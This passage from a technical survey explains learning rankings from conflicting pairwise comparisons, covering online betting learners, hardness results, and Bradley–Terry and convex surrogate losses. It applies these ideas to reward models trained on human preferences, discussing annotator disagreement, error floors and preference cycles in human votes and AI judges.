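### From bets to a fixed sample

The betting algorithm also works as an ordinary learner when comparisons come independently from a fixed source. The learner runs it once through T comparisons, which produces T successive predictors, and then picks one of them at random. Each predictor existed before the next comparison arrived, so its expected loss on that comparison is its true error. The average true error of the predictors is therefore the expected share of lost bets. This exceeds the error of the best ranking by at most the regret divided by T, which is on the order of

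√(n log³n / T).

Setting this equal to ε gives a sample size on the order of n log³n/ε². Exact ERM over rankings needs about n/ε² comparisons and memorising needs about n²/ε², so the efficient learner needs only about log³n times as many comparisons as ERM. To get a good result with high probability, rather than just on average, Kanade and Steinke test all the predictors on fresh comparisons and keep the best one.

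### Why this does not contradict NP-hardness

If some ranking agrees with 99% of the comparisons from a source, this learner predicts about 99% of new ones correctly. Yet finding a ranking that agrees with even 51% of them is NP-hard. Guruswami, Manokaran and Raghavendra proved this in 2008 assuming the Unique Games Conjecture, which was proved in October 2026. The two results are compatible because accurate predictions don't show that a good ranking exists. Suppose the comparisons form many separate cycles of three items. Every ranking gets at least a third of the comparisons wrong, but a predictor that repeats the cycles gets them all right. An algorithm for the NP-hard problem would have to distinguish such data from nearly consistent data, and the predictor can be accurate on both.

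No predictor can beat chance on coin flips, so accuracy separates them from nearly consistent answers. Therefore, data sets with many more than n log³n comparisons can be hard to rank only if their conflicts follow patterns that a cyclic predictor can learn.

Someone who needs a ranking can extract a reasonably good one from the predictor if the source draws all pairs equally often. Let ν be the error of the best ranking. The predictor's error is at most ν + ε, so the predictor and the best ranking disagree on at most a fraction 2ν + ε of the pairs. Drawing one answer from the predictor for every pair gives a complete tournament, and the approximation scheme for tournaments finds a ranking that fits it almost as well as possible. That ranking's error is at most about 3ν + 2ε on average.

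For other sources, extracting a ranking from a predictor can be as hard as the original problem. Errors on frequently compared pairs then matter more than errors on rare ones, but the tournament algorithms count every pair equally. An efficient method for turning an accurate predictor into a ranking of similar accuracy, whenever such a ranking exists, would give an efficient proper learner, which cannot exist unless RP = NP. In the running example, a predictor that has memorised the six comparisons makes no errors on the sample, and finding the ranking closest to it means solving the original fitting problem.

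The efficient learner also needs a fixed list of items. *Complexity Theoretic Limitations on Learning Halfspaces* (2015) shows, under a complexity assumption, that improper learning is also hard when the learner must handle new items described by features.

### Choosing from more than two items

Kleinberg and his co-authors originally asked about a game in which any number of items can be available in a round. The learner picks one and competes with the rule of always picking the highest-ranked available item. For instance, an advertising system may have to choose among the ads that match a search and still have budget left.

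Kanade and Steinke proved that an efficient learner for this game could also learn any *disjunction*, such as "x₁ is true or x₂ is false", in the agnostic case. They create one item for each condition and an extra item called "none". For each example, the available items are "none" and the conditions that hold. A ranking that places the items for "x₁ is true" and "x₂ is false" above "none", and all other items below it, picks "none" exactly when the disjunction is false. A learner that competes with the best ranking therefore predicts as well as the best disjunction. Such a learner would also solve Leslie Valiant's 1984 problem of learning formulas that join several "and" conditions with "or".

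In their 2012 revision, Kanade and Steinke acknowledged that the matrix method had settled the case of pairs but left open the case of three or more items. If at most k items are available at a time, for constant k, memorising the best choice for each set gives regret on the order of √(nᵏT). Emamjomeh-Zadeh, Luo and colleagues (2020) still described competing with the best ranking in the general game as apparently computationally hard.

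### The cost of proposing a ranking

Requiring the learner to produce a ranking can also increase the number of rounds, even if the learner has unlimited computing time. In the game of proposed rankings and corrections that Alon and colleagues study, a proper learner facing up to k false replies needs on the order of n log n + nk rounds, while an improper learner needs at most n log n + k.

The improper learner gives every ranking a weight of 1 and predicts each pair by weighted majority. After a reply, it halves the weight of all rankings that agreed with its mistaken prediction. These hold at least half of the total weight, so the total falls to at most 3/4 of what it was. The true ranking loses weight only when a reply is false, so it keeps a weight of at least 2⁻ᵏ. The number of replies is therefore at most

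(ln(n!) + k·ln 2) / ln(4/3),

or 1,505 for 100 items and 100 false replies.

To show that a proper learner can do much worse, Alon and colleagues arrange the items in a cycle, 1 ≻ 2 ≻ … ≻ n ≻ 1. Cutting the cycle at any one comparison gives a ranking that violates only that comparison, and these n rankings are the candidates for the true one. Any ranking the learner proposes violates some comparison in the cycle, and the user names one. This reply is true for every candidate except the one cut at that comparison, so the user must name a comparison at least k + 1 times to rule out its candidate. The learner can be sure only after n − 1 candidates are ruled out, which takes at least (n − 1)(k + 1) rounds, or 9,999 with the same numbers.

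An improper learner can avoid this by predicting the whole cycle. If the user then calls any comparison in the cycle wrong, that reply is false for all candidates except one. After 2k + 1 such replies, at most one candidate remains.

The increase arises because the user sees the ranking before choosing the pair. In the betting game, the adversary fixes the pairs in advance. A learner can then draw a complete ranking at random in each round, according to the advisers' weights, and have regret on the order of √(n log n · T), but it needs exponential time. Kanade and Steinke recount that Kleinberg and his co-authors proved that no efficient learner of this kind can have vanishing average regret unless RP = NP.

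### The centre of gravity when replies may be false

The centre-of-gravity method that assumes all replies are true discards every score vector that contradicts a reply. A single false reply would permanently remove the true ranking, so the learner has to lower the weight of contradicting score vectors instead.

Halving the weight of every ranking that disagrees with a reply, as the improper learner does, would create sudden jumps in weight across the cube of score vectors. Grünbaum's theorem extends to uneven weights only if they are *log-concave*, meaning that their logarithm is a concave function, which rules out separate peaks. Alon and colleagues therefore use a penalty that increases gradually. Suppose that the proposal places i above j and the user objects. The learner multiplies the weight at each score vector x by

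exp(−max(0, 1 + γn(x_i − x_j))),

where γ is a large constant. This keeps the weights log-concave. Every score vector that places i above j loses at least a factor of e, and by Grünbaum's theorem these vectors hold at least 1/e of the total weight. Each reply therefore reduces the total by at least 23%.

A true reply barely affects the score vectors that produce the true ranking. These vectors already place j above i, so the penalty applies only to those where j leads by less than 1/(γn), and neighbouring scores are typically about 1/n apart. The exponent of the penalty is at most 1/γ on average after a true reply, but it can be as large as 1 + γn after a false one. One false reply can therefore cancel the progress of about n true ones, which produces the term nk.

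### Fewer rounds when features determine the ranking

If d features determine the true ranking, Alon and colleagues reduce the number of rounds to the order of d² log n + dk. Their learner weights each ranking that the features can express. It places i above j if the rankings that do so hold more than 1 − 1/(d + 1) of the total weight, and fills in the rest of the order in any consistent way.

Such large majorities cannot form a cycle. If they did, the difference vectors around the cycle would add up to zero, and a theorem of Constantin Carathéodory implies that some d + 1 or fewer of them would have a positive combination equal to zero. No feature weights can satisfy all of those comparisons, so every ranking in the class would violate at least one. But the rankings that violate each comparison hold less than 1/(d + 1) of the total weight on rankings, so the rankings that violate at least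 one of them hold less than the total. Some ranking must therefore satisfy them all, which is a contradiction. With two features, a majority must exceed two thirds, so the majorities among Condorcet's three voters, which are exactly two thirds, are too small.

Each reply halves at least a 1/(d + 1) share of the total weight. For 100 items with two features and k false replies, this limits the number of rounds to about 55 + 4.2k, or 471 with 100 false replies. A variant proposes only rankings that some weighting of the features produces, so it can also rank new items. The best lower bound is on the order of d log n + dk, and its first term is smaller than the upper bound's by a factor of d.

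All these bounds are on the number of rounds, not computing time. Alon and colleagues suggest approximating the centre of gravity by averaging randomly sampled score vectors, rather than computing it explicitly. This should take polynomial time, but they leave the proof to future work. The method for features, as stated, keeps a separate weight for each of up to n^O(d) rankings.

An efficient version for arbitrary rankings would not contradict the hardness theorems either. If the learner changes its ranking only when a comparison contradicts it, and the best ranking is wrong in a fraction ε of T rounds, the bound on the learner's mistakes is on the order of n log n + nεT. This exceeds T unless ε is below about 1/n, so the bound is trivial for the nearly consistent data in those theorems, where ε stays fixed as n grows.

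## What logistic and other convex losses find instead

A predictor whose answers contradict each other is of little use to someone who wants scores. People usually get scores by minimising a function of the score differences that is easier to optimise than the number of violated comparisons.

Minimising the number of violations is NP-hard, and the count gives a search little guidance because it stays the same when the scores change slightly, then jumps when two items trade places. A *surrogate loss* instead gives each comparison a penalty that changes gradually with the winner's lead in score. Surrogates are usually *convex*, which means that a straight line between two points on the loss's graph never runs below the graph. The total over all comparisons is also a convex function of the scores, because each lead is a weighted sum of scores. If no small change to the scores lowers such a function,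 no large change does either, so standard methods find the minimum in polynomial time.

### The Bradley–Terry likelihood

The most common surrogate comes from a model that Ernst Zermelo introduced in 1929 and that Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry formulated again in 1952, as *Bradley-Terry model under general comparison graphs* (2026) recounts. In the *Bradley–Terry model*, each item i has a positive strength π_i and beats item j with probability π_i/(π_i + π_j). Writing each strength as e^(s_i) turns this into

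P(i beats j) = 1/(1 + e^(−(s_i − s_j))),

so the probability depends only on the lead in score. A lead of 1 gives a 73% chance of winning, and a lead of 2 gives 88%.

If the comparisons are independent, the probability of the whole data set, called its *likelihood*, is the product of the probabilities of the individual results. The scores that maximise this product also minimise the negative of its logarithm, which is a sum over the comparisons:

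Σ ln(1 + e^(−(s_winner − s_loser))).

The lead is s·x, where x is the difference vector e_winner − e_loser, so each term is ln(1 + e^(−s·x)). *Logistic regression*, the standard method for predicting yes-or-no outcomes, minimises this loss. It usually adds a constant to the weighted sum, but for comparisons the constant must be zero, because swapping the two items must also swap their probabilities. If the scores come from features, the same formula applies to differences between feature vectors.

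The *hinge loss* is max(0, 1 − lead), the amount by which the winner's lead falls short of one point. Minimising it together with a penalty on the length of the weight vector gives the *ranking support vector machine*. Werner cites Ralf Herbrich and colleagues (1999) and Thorsten Joachims (2002) for this method.

| Winner's lead | 0–1 loss | Logistic loss | Hinge loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| −2 | 1 | 2.13 | 3 |
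| −1 | 1 | 1.31 | 2 |
| 0 | 1 | 0.69 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 0.31 | 0 |
| 2 | 0 | 0.13 | 0 |

Both surrogate losses penalize large violations more than small ones, and the logistic loss keeps falling as the score gap in a correctly ordered pair grows. The 0–1 loss depends only on whether each comparison is violated, so minimizing it can produce a different ranking.

### Correct models and consistent data

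If the Bradley–Terry model is correct, i beats j more than half of the time exactly when i has the higher score. The majority preferences then cannot form a cycle, and sorting by score agrees with all of them, so no ranking has a lower true error. Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar prove in *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?* (2026) that the scores with the lowest expected logistic loss reproduce the true probabilities on every pair that the source compares. With enough data, logistic regression therefore finds the best ranking for such a source without a difficult search.

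How much data it takes depends on which pairs people compare. If only a handful of comparisons connect two groups of items, those few results determine how the groups rank against each other, no matter how many comparisons each group has internally. Pukdee and colleagues measure this with a *connectivity* value, which for free scores is a standard measure of how well connected a graph is. In their experiments with 16 synthetic items, accuracy was reliably poor when connectivity was low, but high connectivity did not guarantee good accuracy. Large differences between the true scores also helped, because moderate errors in the estimates then rarely changed the order.

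On perfectly consistent data the likelihood has no maximum. Raising the score of an item that never loses always improves the fit, so its score grows without limit. Noothigattu, Peters and Procaccia (2020), in *Axioms for Learning from Pairwise Comparisons*, give the exact condition for a finite maximum: within every connected group of items, every item must be reachable from every other by following arrows from winners to losers. The unlimited growth does not harm the ranking. Once the total loss falls below ln 2 (about 0.69), every comparison has a loss below ln 2, so every winner scores higher than its loser.

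In the running example, D never wins, so its score falls without limit, while A, B and C end up with equal scores. The fit correctly ranks D last but doesn't distinguish among the three rankings that tie for the fewest violations.

To keep the scores finite, people often add a penalty such as half the sum of the squared scores. This penalty can reverse a comparison even when the data are consistent. Suppose A beats B once and B beats C ten times. With the penalty, the scores are about 0.54 for A, 0.70 for B and −1.25 for C. B ranks above A, despite losing to it, because ten wins push a score up against the penalty more than one win does.

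### A fit that overrides a majority

Suppose people compare each pair of items A, B and C 100 times. A beats B 51–49, A beats C 51–49, and B beats C 100–0. The ranking A, B, C agrees with every majority and violates 49 + 49 + 0 = 98 comparisons, the fewest possible. The Bradley–Terry scores are about 0.71 for B, 0 for A and −0.80 for C. Ranking by score gives B, A, C, which violates 51 + 49 + 0 = 100 comparisons.

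| Result | Observed share | Bradley–Terry prediction |
|---|---|---|
| A beats B | 51% | 33% |
| A beats C | 51% | 69% |
| B beats C | 100% | 82% |

No finite lead fits a 100–0 result exactly, so widening the gap between B and C always lowers the logistic loss on that pair. A's nearly even results against both keep its score between theirs. Scoring A level with B or higher would raise the total loss from about 172.5 to at least 180.7. Minimizing the hinge loss doesn't find the best ranking here either, because it ties A and B, one point ahead of C.

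Collecting more data with the same percentages would not change the scores. Logistic regression can therefore rank a pair of items against the majority even when the majorities contain no cycle and the best ranking is obvious.

### Why the scores follow the number of wins

B comes first because it has the most wins, with 149 against 102 for A and 49 for C. At the minimum of the logistic loss, the derivative with respect to each score is zero. The derivative for item i is the number of wins the model predicts for i minus its actual number of wins, so the two must be equal. In the table, the model predicts 33 wins for A against B and 69 against C, which add up to A's actual total of 102.

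If every pair has the same number of comparisons, an item with score t has a predicted total proportional to

Σ_j 1/(1 + e^(−(t − s_j))),

counting half a win against itself. This sum rises with t, so an item with more wins always has a higher score. Sorting by Bradley–Terry scores is then the same as sorting by wins.

Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026), in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*, trace the condition that predicted wins equal actual wins back to Zermelo. Sorting by wins is the *Borda count*, a voting rule that scores each item by its average chance of beating a randomly chosen opponent. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, prove that the fitted scores still rank items by Borda count when the loss includes a penalty on squared scores, provided all pairs are equally likely to come up. The theorem holds even if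 the answers depend on things the model doesn't observe, such as who is answering.

When every pair carries equal weight, the approximation factor of 5 for sorting by wins therefore also applies to ranking by Bradley–Terry scores. In the three-item example, the ratio is only 100/98.

Replacing each pair's results with the majority's choice before fitting changes the order to A, B, C, because A then has two wins, B one and C none. Halpern and colleagues point out that this turns the method into another voting rule, the *Copeland rule*, which counts majority victories and so treats 51–49 and 100–0 as the same result.

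### What a misspecified model recovers

A model is *misspecified* if no choice of its parameters gives the true probabilities. Under the Bradley–Terry model, the odds for A against C must equal the odds for A against B multiplied by the odds for B against C. In the example, A's odds are about 1.04 against both B and C, but B's odds against C are infinite, so no scores give the true probabilities.

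Pukdee and colleagues show what the logistic loss finds in such cases. Let p be the true probability that one item of a pair beats the other, and let q be the model's prediction. Up to a constant, the expected logistic loss is the average over the compared pairs of

p·ln(p/q) + (1 − p)·ln((1 − p)/(1 − q)).

This quantity, the *Kullback–Leibler divergence*, is zero when q = p, grows as the prediction gets worse, and becomes infinite if q gives zero probability to a possible outcome. The fit is therefore the Bradley–Terry model closest to the truth by this measure, with each pair weighted by how often people compare it. In the three-item example, the divergence is about 0.07 for each of A's two pairs and 0.20 for the pair B and C. Tying A with B would make their pair almost exact but raise the other two divergences to 0.14 and 0.28.

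The weighting means that the ranking can depend on how often people compare each pair. Suppose B still beats C every time, but people compare them only twice, while the other two pairs still have 100 comparisons each. The fit then puts A narrowly first. With three comparisons of B and C, B is first again. Adding comparisons between A and B can also put A first, but it takes more than 2,450 of them at the same 51–49 split. The ranking with the fewest violations is A, B, C in all these cases, because it agrees with every majority.

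Pukdee and colleagues tested the theory by altering a synthetic Bradley–Terry source so that no scores fit it exactly but the closest scores stayed the same. With about 131,000 comparisons, the learned scores were close to the target for both sources, but the predicted probabilities were off by an average of 6.6 percentage points for the altered source and 2.8 for the original. More data brings the learned scores closer to the best available ones but cannot remove the error that remains because no scores fit the altered source exactly.

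The Bradley–Terry model can also hold when the comparisons don't come from noisy scores. It is exactly right if winners and losers are drawn independently from two separate sources, and an item's score is then the logarithm of the ratio of its frequency among winners to its frequency among losers. Winners and losers could be independent if one program writes the good answers and another writes the bad ones. Independence is less likely if the good answer in each pair is an edited version of the bad one.

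### Inconsistency with little noise

In binary classification, a surrogate loss is *consistent* if, when the learner may use any function, its error rate approaches the minimum whenever its surrogate loss does. A convex loss is consistent if its graph slopes downwards at zero, as it does for the logistic and hinge losses.

*The asymptotics of ranking algorithms* (Duchi, Mackey and Jordan, 2013) shows that the consistency of convex surrogates in classification doesn't carry over to ranking. Classification theory lets the learner answer each input separately, whereas ranking scores tie together the answers on different pairs. Minimising a consistent surrogate would produce a ranking with the fewest expected violations, which is NP-hard to find in general. A computer can minimise most convex functions in polynomial time, and none of those can be consistent for ranking unless P = NP.

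That argument uses sources whose majorities conflict, but convex losses can also fail when the best ranking is easy to find. *The asymptotics of ranking algorithms* defines such a *low-noise* condition using each pair's net margin, the number of wins minus the number of losses. Whenever i leads j and j leads k, i must lead k by at least the sum of those two margins, which rules out cycles. Duchi and colleagues prove that no convex loss on score differences is consistent under this condition, even if it requires larger score differences for stronger preferences.

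The earlier example does not meet the condition, because A's margin over C is only 2, while the other two margins add up to 102. It does so if people compare A with C 10,000 times and A wins 5,051 of them:

| Pair | Result | Net margin |
|---|---|---|
| A and B | 51–49 | 2 |
| B and C | 100–0 | 100 |
| A and C | 5,051–4,949 | 102 |

The many comparisons between A and C keep their scores almost equal, and the 100–0 result puts B well above both. The Bradley–Terry fit places B first, with a predicted 74% chance of beating A, although A wins 51% of the time.

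This failure can occur only when some pairs are compared more often than others. If every pair were compared equally often, then under the low-noise condition an item that leads another would also do at least as well against every third item. It would therefore have more wins, and the logistic fit would order the items correctly.

Duchi and colleagues recommend combining many people's partial preferences into fuller data, such as a relevance score for every item, before fitting a model. Consistent convex losses exist for some measures based on such scores, including the usual measures of search quality, which give more weight to the top of the list.

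The logistic loss does have guarantees in an easier ranking problem, where each item is either good or bad and every comparison is between a good item and a bad one. *Ranking with Abstention* (2023) credits these guarantees to Gao and Zhou and notes that Uematsu and Lee proved the hinge loss inconsistent even in this setting. *Quantifying Learning Guarantees for Convex but Inconsistent Surrogates* (2018) bounds the worst-case loss from using an inconsistent quadratic surrogate.

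### Surrogates on features

When features determine the scores, a convex loss can do far worse. Suppose each answer has one feature. In 99 of 100 comparisons, the winner's value is 0.01 higher than the loser's, and in the other it is 1 lower. Any positive weight violates only one comparison.

A weight of zero gives every winner a lead of zero. Whether a small positive or a small negative weight lowers the loss then depends only on the sum of the differences, which is

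99 × 0.01 − 1 = −0.01.

Because this is negative, every convex loss that slopes downwards at zero has its minimum at a negative weight, which violates 99 of the 100 comparisons. This is a version of an example from *Minimizing The Misclassification Error Rate Using a Surrogate Convex Loss* (Ben-David, Loker and colleagues, 2012). The paper proves that for any convex loss, and however small the best error is, the weights that minimise the loss can have an error arbitrarily close to 100%.

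Reversing the sign of the weight would fix this particular example. A more general remedy is to require that the best weights separate most pairs clearly. Suppose that no difference vector is longer than 1, and that some weights of length at most B give the winner a lead of at least one point in all but a share ν of the comparisons. The hinge loss of those weights is zero on most comparisons and at most B + 1 on the rest, so its average is at most (B + 1)ν. Since the hinge loss is never smaller than the 0–1 loss, the weights that minimise it violate at most a share

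(B + 1)·ν

of the comparisons. Ben-David and colleagues show that no convex loss can guarantee less than half of this, as long as the guarantee is below 50%. For large B, the logistic loss behaves much like the hinge loss, while the bound for the squared hinge loss grows like B² and the one for the exponential loss grows exponentially. In the example with one feature, the weight must be 100 to turn a difference of 0.01 into a lead of one point. The guarantee is then 101%, which is no guarantee at all.

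The same reasoning gives a bound for free scores. If the items in the best ranking have scores n, …, 2, 1, every satisfied comparison has a hinge loss of zero and every violated one has a loss of at most n. Minimising the hinge loss therefore gives a ranking with at most n times the minimum number of violations, whichever pairs people compare. The specialised distance-based algorithm achieves a much smaller factor, on the order of log n · log log n.

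Convex losses do much better when the differences between items are spread out evenly. Let opt again be the smallest error of any weights. Ji, Ahn and colleagues (2022), in *Agnostic Learnability of Halfspaces via Logistic Loss*, prove that for Gaussian differences, and others whose density varies smoothly with direction, the weights that minimise the logistic loss have an error of at most the order of

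opt · ln(1/opt).

Ilias Diakonikolas and colleagues had already proved that no convex loss that falls as the lead grows can guarantee a better order than this, even for well-behaved sources.

If the density can change abruptly, the error can be on the order of √opt instead. Ji and colleagues prove this with a two-dimensional source where the best rule looks only at the first coordinate. Most points are spread evenly over a disc and have correct labels. More points with correct labels lie in thin strips along the dividing line, in the upper right and lower left. The best rule classifies the points in the strips correctly but only by small margins, so tilting the line away from them lowers the logistic loss. A small group of points with wrong labels pulls the line in the same direction. The tilted line then misclassifies a share of the disc on the order of √opt. The constant in the proof is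 small, so the bound is informative only when opt is tiny. If opt is one in a million, the logistic fit has at least five times that error.

Ji and colleagues also show that solving one more convex problem fixes this. After logistic regression has found a rough direction, the learner minimises the hinge loss max(0, −lead), which is zero for correct answers, however small the lead. The points in the strips then no longer affect the line. Zero weights would minimise this loss, so the learner must keep the weights within a restricted region. This second step brings the error back down to the order of opt · ln(1/opt) without the smoothness condition.

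### When the fewest violations is the wrong goal

Putting B first in the three-item example can be a sensible decision. If people were evenly divided between A and B, A would still have a 46% chance of winning at least 51 of 100 comparisons, so the direct evidence for A is weak. The results against C are strong indirect evidence for B, because B beat C every time and A barely beat it. Someone who believes that a single quality underlies all the results should conclude that B is better. If A still wins 51% after a million comparisons, chance no longer explains the majority and this defence fails, but the Bradley–Terry fit still puts B first.

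A ranking also doesn't show how strong a preference is, and someone acting on it may need to know whether 51% or 99% of people share it. Logistic regression estimates these probabilities accurately if the model is correct. If it isn't, the predictions can match each item's total wins and still be wrong for individual pairs, like the 33% chance that the fit gives A against B.

Average approval may itself be the goal. B beats a randomly chosen opponent 74.5% of the time, compared with 51% for A. Halpern and colleagues describe the Borda count as favouring options that are broadly acceptable over ones that a narrow majority supports. They also give the classic criticism that bland options can beat distinctive ones that people either love or hate. Average approval also depends on which alternatives are included, so removing C would put A first.

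The share of people who prefer an answer is also different from how much people benefit from it. If 60% of people slightly prefer one answer and 40% strongly prefer the other, their comparisons may look the same as if everyone's preference were equally strong. Comparisons alone therefore generally can't determine an option's average value to people. Siththaranjan and colleagues contrast this with fitting numerical ratings by least squares, which recovers each option's average value to the people who rate it.

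Noothigattu and colleagues show that Bradley–Terry scores have some properties desirable in a voting rule. An extra win for an item never lowers its score relative to any other item. If item A beats item B more often than it loses to B, and has more wins and fewer losses than B against every other item, A never scores lower than B. But A can score higher than B in each of two data sets and lower than B when the data sets are combined.

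These guarantees weaken when items are scored by their features. Halpern and colleagues cite a theorem that a linear scoring rule fitted with a convex loss can reverse a preference that everyone shares. If the two items have similar features, their comparison has little influence on the weights, and other comparisons can outweigh it.

Someone who wants the fewest violations can still start from the logistic fit and move single items for as long as that reduces the count. In the three-item example, moving A above B lowers the count from 100 to 98.

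## What this means for reward models trained on human comparisons

A *reward model* is a program that scores an AI system's answers. Developers train it on human comparisons so that the answers people prefer get higher scores. They then use the scores to train the AI system or to choose among its answers. Developers train most reward models by minimising the logistic loss, so the training is a large-scale case of fitting a ranking to conflicting comparisons.

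### The halfspace in the last layer

A reward model usually starts as a language model trained to predict text. The network converts a prompt and an answer into a long list of numbers, the features φ(answer). Developers replace the layer that predicts the next word with a vector w that has one weight per feature, so the score is w·φ(answer). Annotators pick one of two answers to the same prompt, and training adjusts the model to lower the logistic loss on their picks.

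If the features stay fixed, the reward is linear, as Ge, Halpern and colleagues (2024) point out in *Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback*. The model then prefers answer 1 to answer 2 exactly when

w·(φ(answer 1) − φ(answer 2)) > 0,

which is a homogeneous halfspace acting on the difference between two feature vectors.

Pukdee and colleagues trained reward models of this kind on the 4,096 fixed features from the last layer of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, an open language model. They used 10,000 comparisons from each of four data sets and tested all the models on the same pairs of answers from UltraFeedback, one of the four data sets.

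| Training data | Correct on test pairs |
|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | 74.0% |
| PKU-SafeRLHF | 74.8% |
| SHP | 78.4% |
| UltraFeedback | 82.2% |

A second reward model, rather than people, labeled the correct answer in each test pair. It gives every answer a single score, so its labels cannot conflict. The errors of 18% to 26% therefore come from the fixed features, the limited and noisy training data, and differences between the training annotators' preferences and the second model's scores, not from human disagreement about the test pairs.

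Developers usually train the whole network, so the features change along with w. They then use the reward model in one of two ways. Reinforcement learning changes the AI system so that its answers score higher on average, with a penalty for moving too far from its original behaviour. *Best-of-N* sampling leaves the system unchanged, draws N answers and returns the highest-scoring one.

### Sparse comparisons and flexible networks

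Annotators disagree, so finding the weights that best fit their comparisons is agnostic halfspace learning, which is NP-hard for arbitrary pairs even when some weights fit almost perfectly. Gaussian features make the problem easier, but some obstacles remain. The hard data sets in these proofs look very different from the data that developers collect, so the proofs do not rule out training a good reward model efficiently in practice.

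Annotators compare only answers to the same prompt, so the graph of comparisons splits into at least one separate piece for each prompt. If each prompt has two answers and one annotator compares them once, each piece is a single comparison. There are then no cycles, and some assignment of scores fits every comparison, whatever the annotators picked. If no answer appears in more than two comparisons, every connected piece is a path or a single loop. The best ranking is still easy to find, because it satisfies every comparison in a piece unless the piece is a loop whose comparisons form a cycle, in which case it violates exactly one. With three comparisons per answer, the problem becomes NP-hard, but only if the pieces can grow without limit. A prompt with four answers has only 24 possible orders, so the best one can be found by checking them all.

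This argument gives each answer its own score, but with fixed features the same weights have to work for every prompt, so they can fail to satisfy comparisons that contain no cycle. The earlier limit on the number of cells also limits how many patterns of outcomes the weights can fit, and it is exact if the difference vectors have no special linear relationships. In that case, a linear reward on Llama's 4,096 features can fit any pattern of outcomes for 4,096 comparisons, half of all patterns for 8,192, and fewer than one in 10⁷⁰ for 10,000. It will therefore almost never fit 10,000 outcomes chosen by coin flips. Training the whole network removes this limit, because billions of adjustable weights can fit almost any outcomes for that many comparisons.

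Even with fixed features, the best fit can be easy to approximate on real data. *Axiom Satisfiability of Linear Rewards in Alignment* (Nasipuri, Ray Chowdhury and Roy, 2026) tested this on data in which groups of five people each ranked four AI-written statements on a question. Each trial used 500 questions and represented each statement by 768 features. The researchers broke any majority cycles by sorting the statements by number of wins, then fitted weights to the remaining majority preferences with a linear program whose penalty works like a hinge loss.

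| Method | All majority preferences reversed | Unanimous preferences reversed |
|---|---|---|
| Linear Bradley–Terry | 17.5% | 2.2% |
| Linear program | 1.4% | 0.4% |

The linear program's weights reverse at most 1.4% of the preferences, so the best possible weights could improve on them by at most 1.4 percentage points. The NP-hardness of finding the best weights therefore matters very little here. However, these percentages were measured on the preferences used for fitting, so they don't show how well the weights predict preferences on other questions. There were at most 3,000 of these preferences, or about four per weight.

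### The error floor

Disagreement between annotators limits a reward model's accuracy, however much data and computing power it has. Suppose a share η of annotators holds the minority view on a pair. The best prediction is the majority view, which a randomly chosen annotator rejects with probability η. The lowest achievable error rate, or *error floor*, is the average of η over all pairs.

Two randomly chosen annotators disagree on the pair with probability D = 2η(1 − η). Solving for η gives

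η = (1 − √(1 − 2D))/2.

For a given average disagreement between annotators, the error floor is lowest when all pairs are equally contested and higher when the disagreement is concentrated on some of the pairs. It is highest when annotators split evenly on some pairs and agree completely on the rest, in which case it equals the average disagreement.

| Average disagreement between two annotators | Lowest possible floor | Highest possible floor |
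|---|---|---|
| 10% | 5.3% | 10% |
| 20% | 11.3% | 20% |
| 30% | 18.4% | 30% |
| 40% | 27.6% | 40% |

The formula also shows that fitting the training data perfectly can make predictions worse. A network that has memorised one annotator's pick and uses it to predict another annotator's pick on the same pair is wrong with probability D, rather than η. If every pair has 30% disagreement, this network has an error of 30%, compared with 18.4% for one that has learned the majority view.

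One person's answers also vary. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* found that people preferred the same response after three days in 68.0% of cases. Agreement was 73.9% when the original choice was "much better" and 58.6% when it was "slightly better". If every changed answer was a reversal, even a reward model trained for one person would have a minimum error rate between 20% and 32%. Some changes may have been moves to "about the same", which would lower this range. The 68.0% figure also has a margin of error of about 11 points because it comes from only 75 comparisons.

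Agreement rates can make raters look more consistent than they are. In *TASTE* (2026), a data set about AI-generated graphic design, five raters judged each pair. On average, 74.1% of them sided with the panel's majority, which *TASTE* takes as the accuracy of a single human rater. But each rater's own vote counts towards the majority, so five raters flipping coins would score 68.75% on average. *TASTE* calculates that a model would reach 76.7% if it got every clear pair right and guessed on the ambiguous ones. It treats any accuracy above 78% as a sign of an error, such as test answers leaking into the training data.

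Annotators agree more when they have a precise criterion. For *Omni-Reward* (2025), a small group of PhD students judged each pair by a written criterion. Their Krippendorff's alpha, a measure of agreement where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, was 0.701. If both labels are equally common, this corresponds to about 15% disagreement and a floor between 8% and 15%. *Omni-Reward* also dropped the 15% of samples on which annotators could not reach a consensus. This makes the test easier, but users will still disagree about such answers.

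The audit of the HelpSteer3 data set in *Uncertainty-Normalized Margins for Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) has a similar limitation. It holds out one annotator's judgement of a pair and keeps the case only if all the others, at least two of them, agree, so it excludes pairs on which the others were split. In the cases it kept, the held-out annotator sided with the others 3.65 percentage points more often when their preferences were strong than when they were weak, so preference strength gives some information about agreement.

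Measured accuracy also depends on how many annotators label each test pair. If 70% of annotators prefer the first answer in a pair, a model that predicts this preference has a 30% chance of being marked wrong when one annotator supplies the label, but a 16% chance when the label is the majority vote of five. The same reward model can therefore look much more accurate on a test that uses majority votes than on one that uses single annotators.

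### Cycles in human votes and AI judgements

The log odds of a comparison between two answers are the logarithm of the ratio of the probability that the first wins to the probability that it loses. Under the Bradley–Terry model, the log odds equal the first answer's score minus the second's, so they add up to zero around any cycle. Xing (2026) proves in *Attention-Limited Reward Learning* that, conversely, if the log odds add up to zero around every cycle, some set of scores reproduces all the probabilities. This condition can fail even when the majorities do not form a cycle. For example, if A beats B 60% of the time, A beats C 60% and B beats C 88%, the log odds around the cycle from A to B to C and back to A add up to about 2.

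Xing tested the condition on votes from Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare answers from two AI models. Excluding ties and rarely compared pairs left 15,001 votes on 74 pairs among 32 models. Even the best-fitting scores left 4.2% of the total squared size of the log odds unexplained. In simulations where the Bradley–Terry model was exactly right, random variation alone left an average of 2.5% unexplained, and it left 4.2% or more less than 1% of the time.

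The votes therefore contain a real cyclic component, but it is small. After correcting for random variation, Xing estimates that using a single score per model loses about 0.0013 bits of information per vote, where a coin flip carries one bit. The votes combine many prompts and voters, so the cyclic component need not exist in any individual's preferences.

AI models also act as judges, and their preferences can form cycles too. Jahan and colleagues checked the judgements of three models from 2024 and 2025 on long answers. They found cycles in 4.7% of cases for GPT-4o, 12.2% for Llama-4 and 15.3% for Gemini-2.5. They counted only cases where the first two judgements form a chain, such as A ≻ B and B ≻ C, so a judge that picked at random would complete a cycle half the time.

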